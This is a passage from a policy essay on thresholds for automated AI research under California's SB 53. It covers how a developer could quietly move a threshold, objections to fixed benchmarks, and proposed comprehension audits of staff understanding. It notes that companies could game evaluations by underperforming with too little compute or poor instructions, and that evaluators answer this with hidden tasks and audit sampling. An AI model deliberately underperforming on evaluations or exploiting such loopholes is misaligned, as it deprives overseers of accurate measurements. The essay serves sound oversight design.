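The entry on evaluators under SB 53 comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Because of the word "any", a developer that uses no outside evaluators has nothing to describe.

A company could still move a threshold under all three. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new text but not the old one, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether a modification is material. Because the developer has 30 days to publish, it could change a threshold on the first of the month, decide on the tenth that its newest model falls below it, and publish the change at the end of the month. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to judge its models under both wordings or to finish a pending determination before changing the threshold. The accord's auditors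 will examine whether controls work, but they could do that thoroughly without checking whether the company has changed the threshold at which the controls apply.

Unlike a voluntary policy, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so any rules for changes that it writes into the framework become a legal duty. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Automated research is internal use, so reporting a finding about it shouldn't depend on whether the company releases the model. The company can still amend its rules, but it has to justify the amendment publicly.

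The accord is also a small example of why definitions belong in the text. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, had to explain that "super intelligence" there refers to AI in general. Others use nearly the same word for AI far beyond human ability, so a threshold that used the term without defining it could mean either.

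### Objections to fixed thresholds

People who work with benchmarks will object that fixed tests become obsolete, or that companies learn to game them. Linking old and new questions solves much of the first problem. To make gaming harder, the evaluator could hide half of the tasks in Schedule A from the people who train the models. If AI completed 80 per cent of the open tasks and only 45 per cent of the hidden ones, the company should use the hidden score. But the hidden tasks can't be completely secret, since the company's own staff did all the tasks in 2026.

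A company that wants to avoid a duty could also game the tests to get low scores, by using too little computing power or poor instructions. This incentive is partly offset when the model is on sale, because high scores help to sell it and customers would notice if the company advertised one score and reported a much lower one to its evaluator. An unreleased model has no customers, so the evaluator has to run some of the tests itself. A list from 2026 will also miss any kind of research that nobody was doing then. The pace test should pick up some of that research, but only after the research has produced better models.

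Another objection is that exact numbers suggest a certainty that nobody has. Anterola and colleagues were careful about this when they studied other risks. Their model of cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they present their inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they proposed no number because they found the evidence too thin to support one. By that standard, "half of the hours in Schedule A" needs some defence. The figure is defensible because it sets the point at which the company will act, without implying that 49 per cent is safe. A speed limit also sets a definite point, even though a driver just above it is hardly more dangerous than one just below.

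A subtler form of the objection appears in a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, which Bodkin and colleagues quote. One researcher thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the worry about an intelligence explosion that prompted it. The imaginary cost clause from 1954 had this flaw, since cheaper hardware could nearly meet it without any automatic programming. The specimen clause partly guards against the problem by letting the chief risk officer declare the threshold met on other evidence. But the officer can't dismiss a test that the company has met for a harmless reason, so the company would have to accept an unnecessary halt or persuade the evaluator to approve a change.

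Companies themselves are more likely to object that strict rules would discourage them from publishing thresholds at all. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, but they can still write a vague one. The duty to comply even gives them a reason to, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act once progress became "substantially" faster. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar pressure between companies: when one adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, it becomes harder for its rivals to keep stricter ones. Their common minimum threshold would ease that pressure, but enforcing it would take an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences. Until such a body exists, the company with the clearest clause takes the greatest legal and commercial risk, and perhaps none will voluntarily adopt a clause as strict as the specimen.

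### Comprehension audits

A threshold for automated research has to define automation or acceleration. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed oral examinations, called comprehension audits, that need no such definition because they test only whether staff still understand the research. The people who directed a contribution, such as an experiment, and accepted its results answer for all of it, regardless of how much agents did, so nobody has to calculate AI's share.

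Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of signs of trouble. They study the code and records before they tell the team about the audit, then hold a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. The meeting might last ninety minutes. For every question about the design, the behaviour of the code or the research process, at least one person on the team must be able to answer thoroughly. For the findings and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. If the only person who understood an important system has left, the remaining staff get about two months to learn it.

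The pause after a failure also covers internal releases. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw what it has already released. If the meeting isn't held in time, the work stops until it is, so a team gains nothing by postponing the meeting.

The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate these sample sizes:

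| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly find at least one failure at a company whose staff couldn't explain 25 per cent of their work. But they would also find at least one 58 per cent of the time at a company where the share was only 5 per cent. A single failure is a good reason to look more closely, which is how Bodkin and colleagues use it. A threshold for the whole company would need to specify a failure rate and use a larger sample.

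Their evidence that understanding is under strain comes from public code at 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests that showed signs of AI use, and 46 per cent as many on the others. But regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so by a rough calculation reviewers were writing at least as many comments per contributor as before, spread over far more lines. That suggests reviewers haven't become lazier, but anyone who relies on them to notice mistakes still has reason to worry.

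No leading AI company has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months and take about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. That would be enough access for the audits, but neither company has agreed to let evaluators test what its staff understand. The auditors would depend on a handful of companies for work, which might make them reluctant to fail any of them.

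The audits can't replace a test of pace, since a team might understand everything it does and still work four times as fast. They would be most useful in the steady-progress case, where staff could lose track of their own systems without the pace changing.

The standard of understanding can also drift. Staff don't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond the level of understanding that "prevails in the industry", so if researchers everywhere came to understand less, that part of the standard would fall too. Auditors and research staff would also revise the grading rules from time to time. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to keep recordings, transcripts or minutes of the meetings in a tamper-proof archive, mainly for appeals. The archive could also reveal a change in the standard if new auditors regularly graded a few of the oldest meetings without seeing the original grades.
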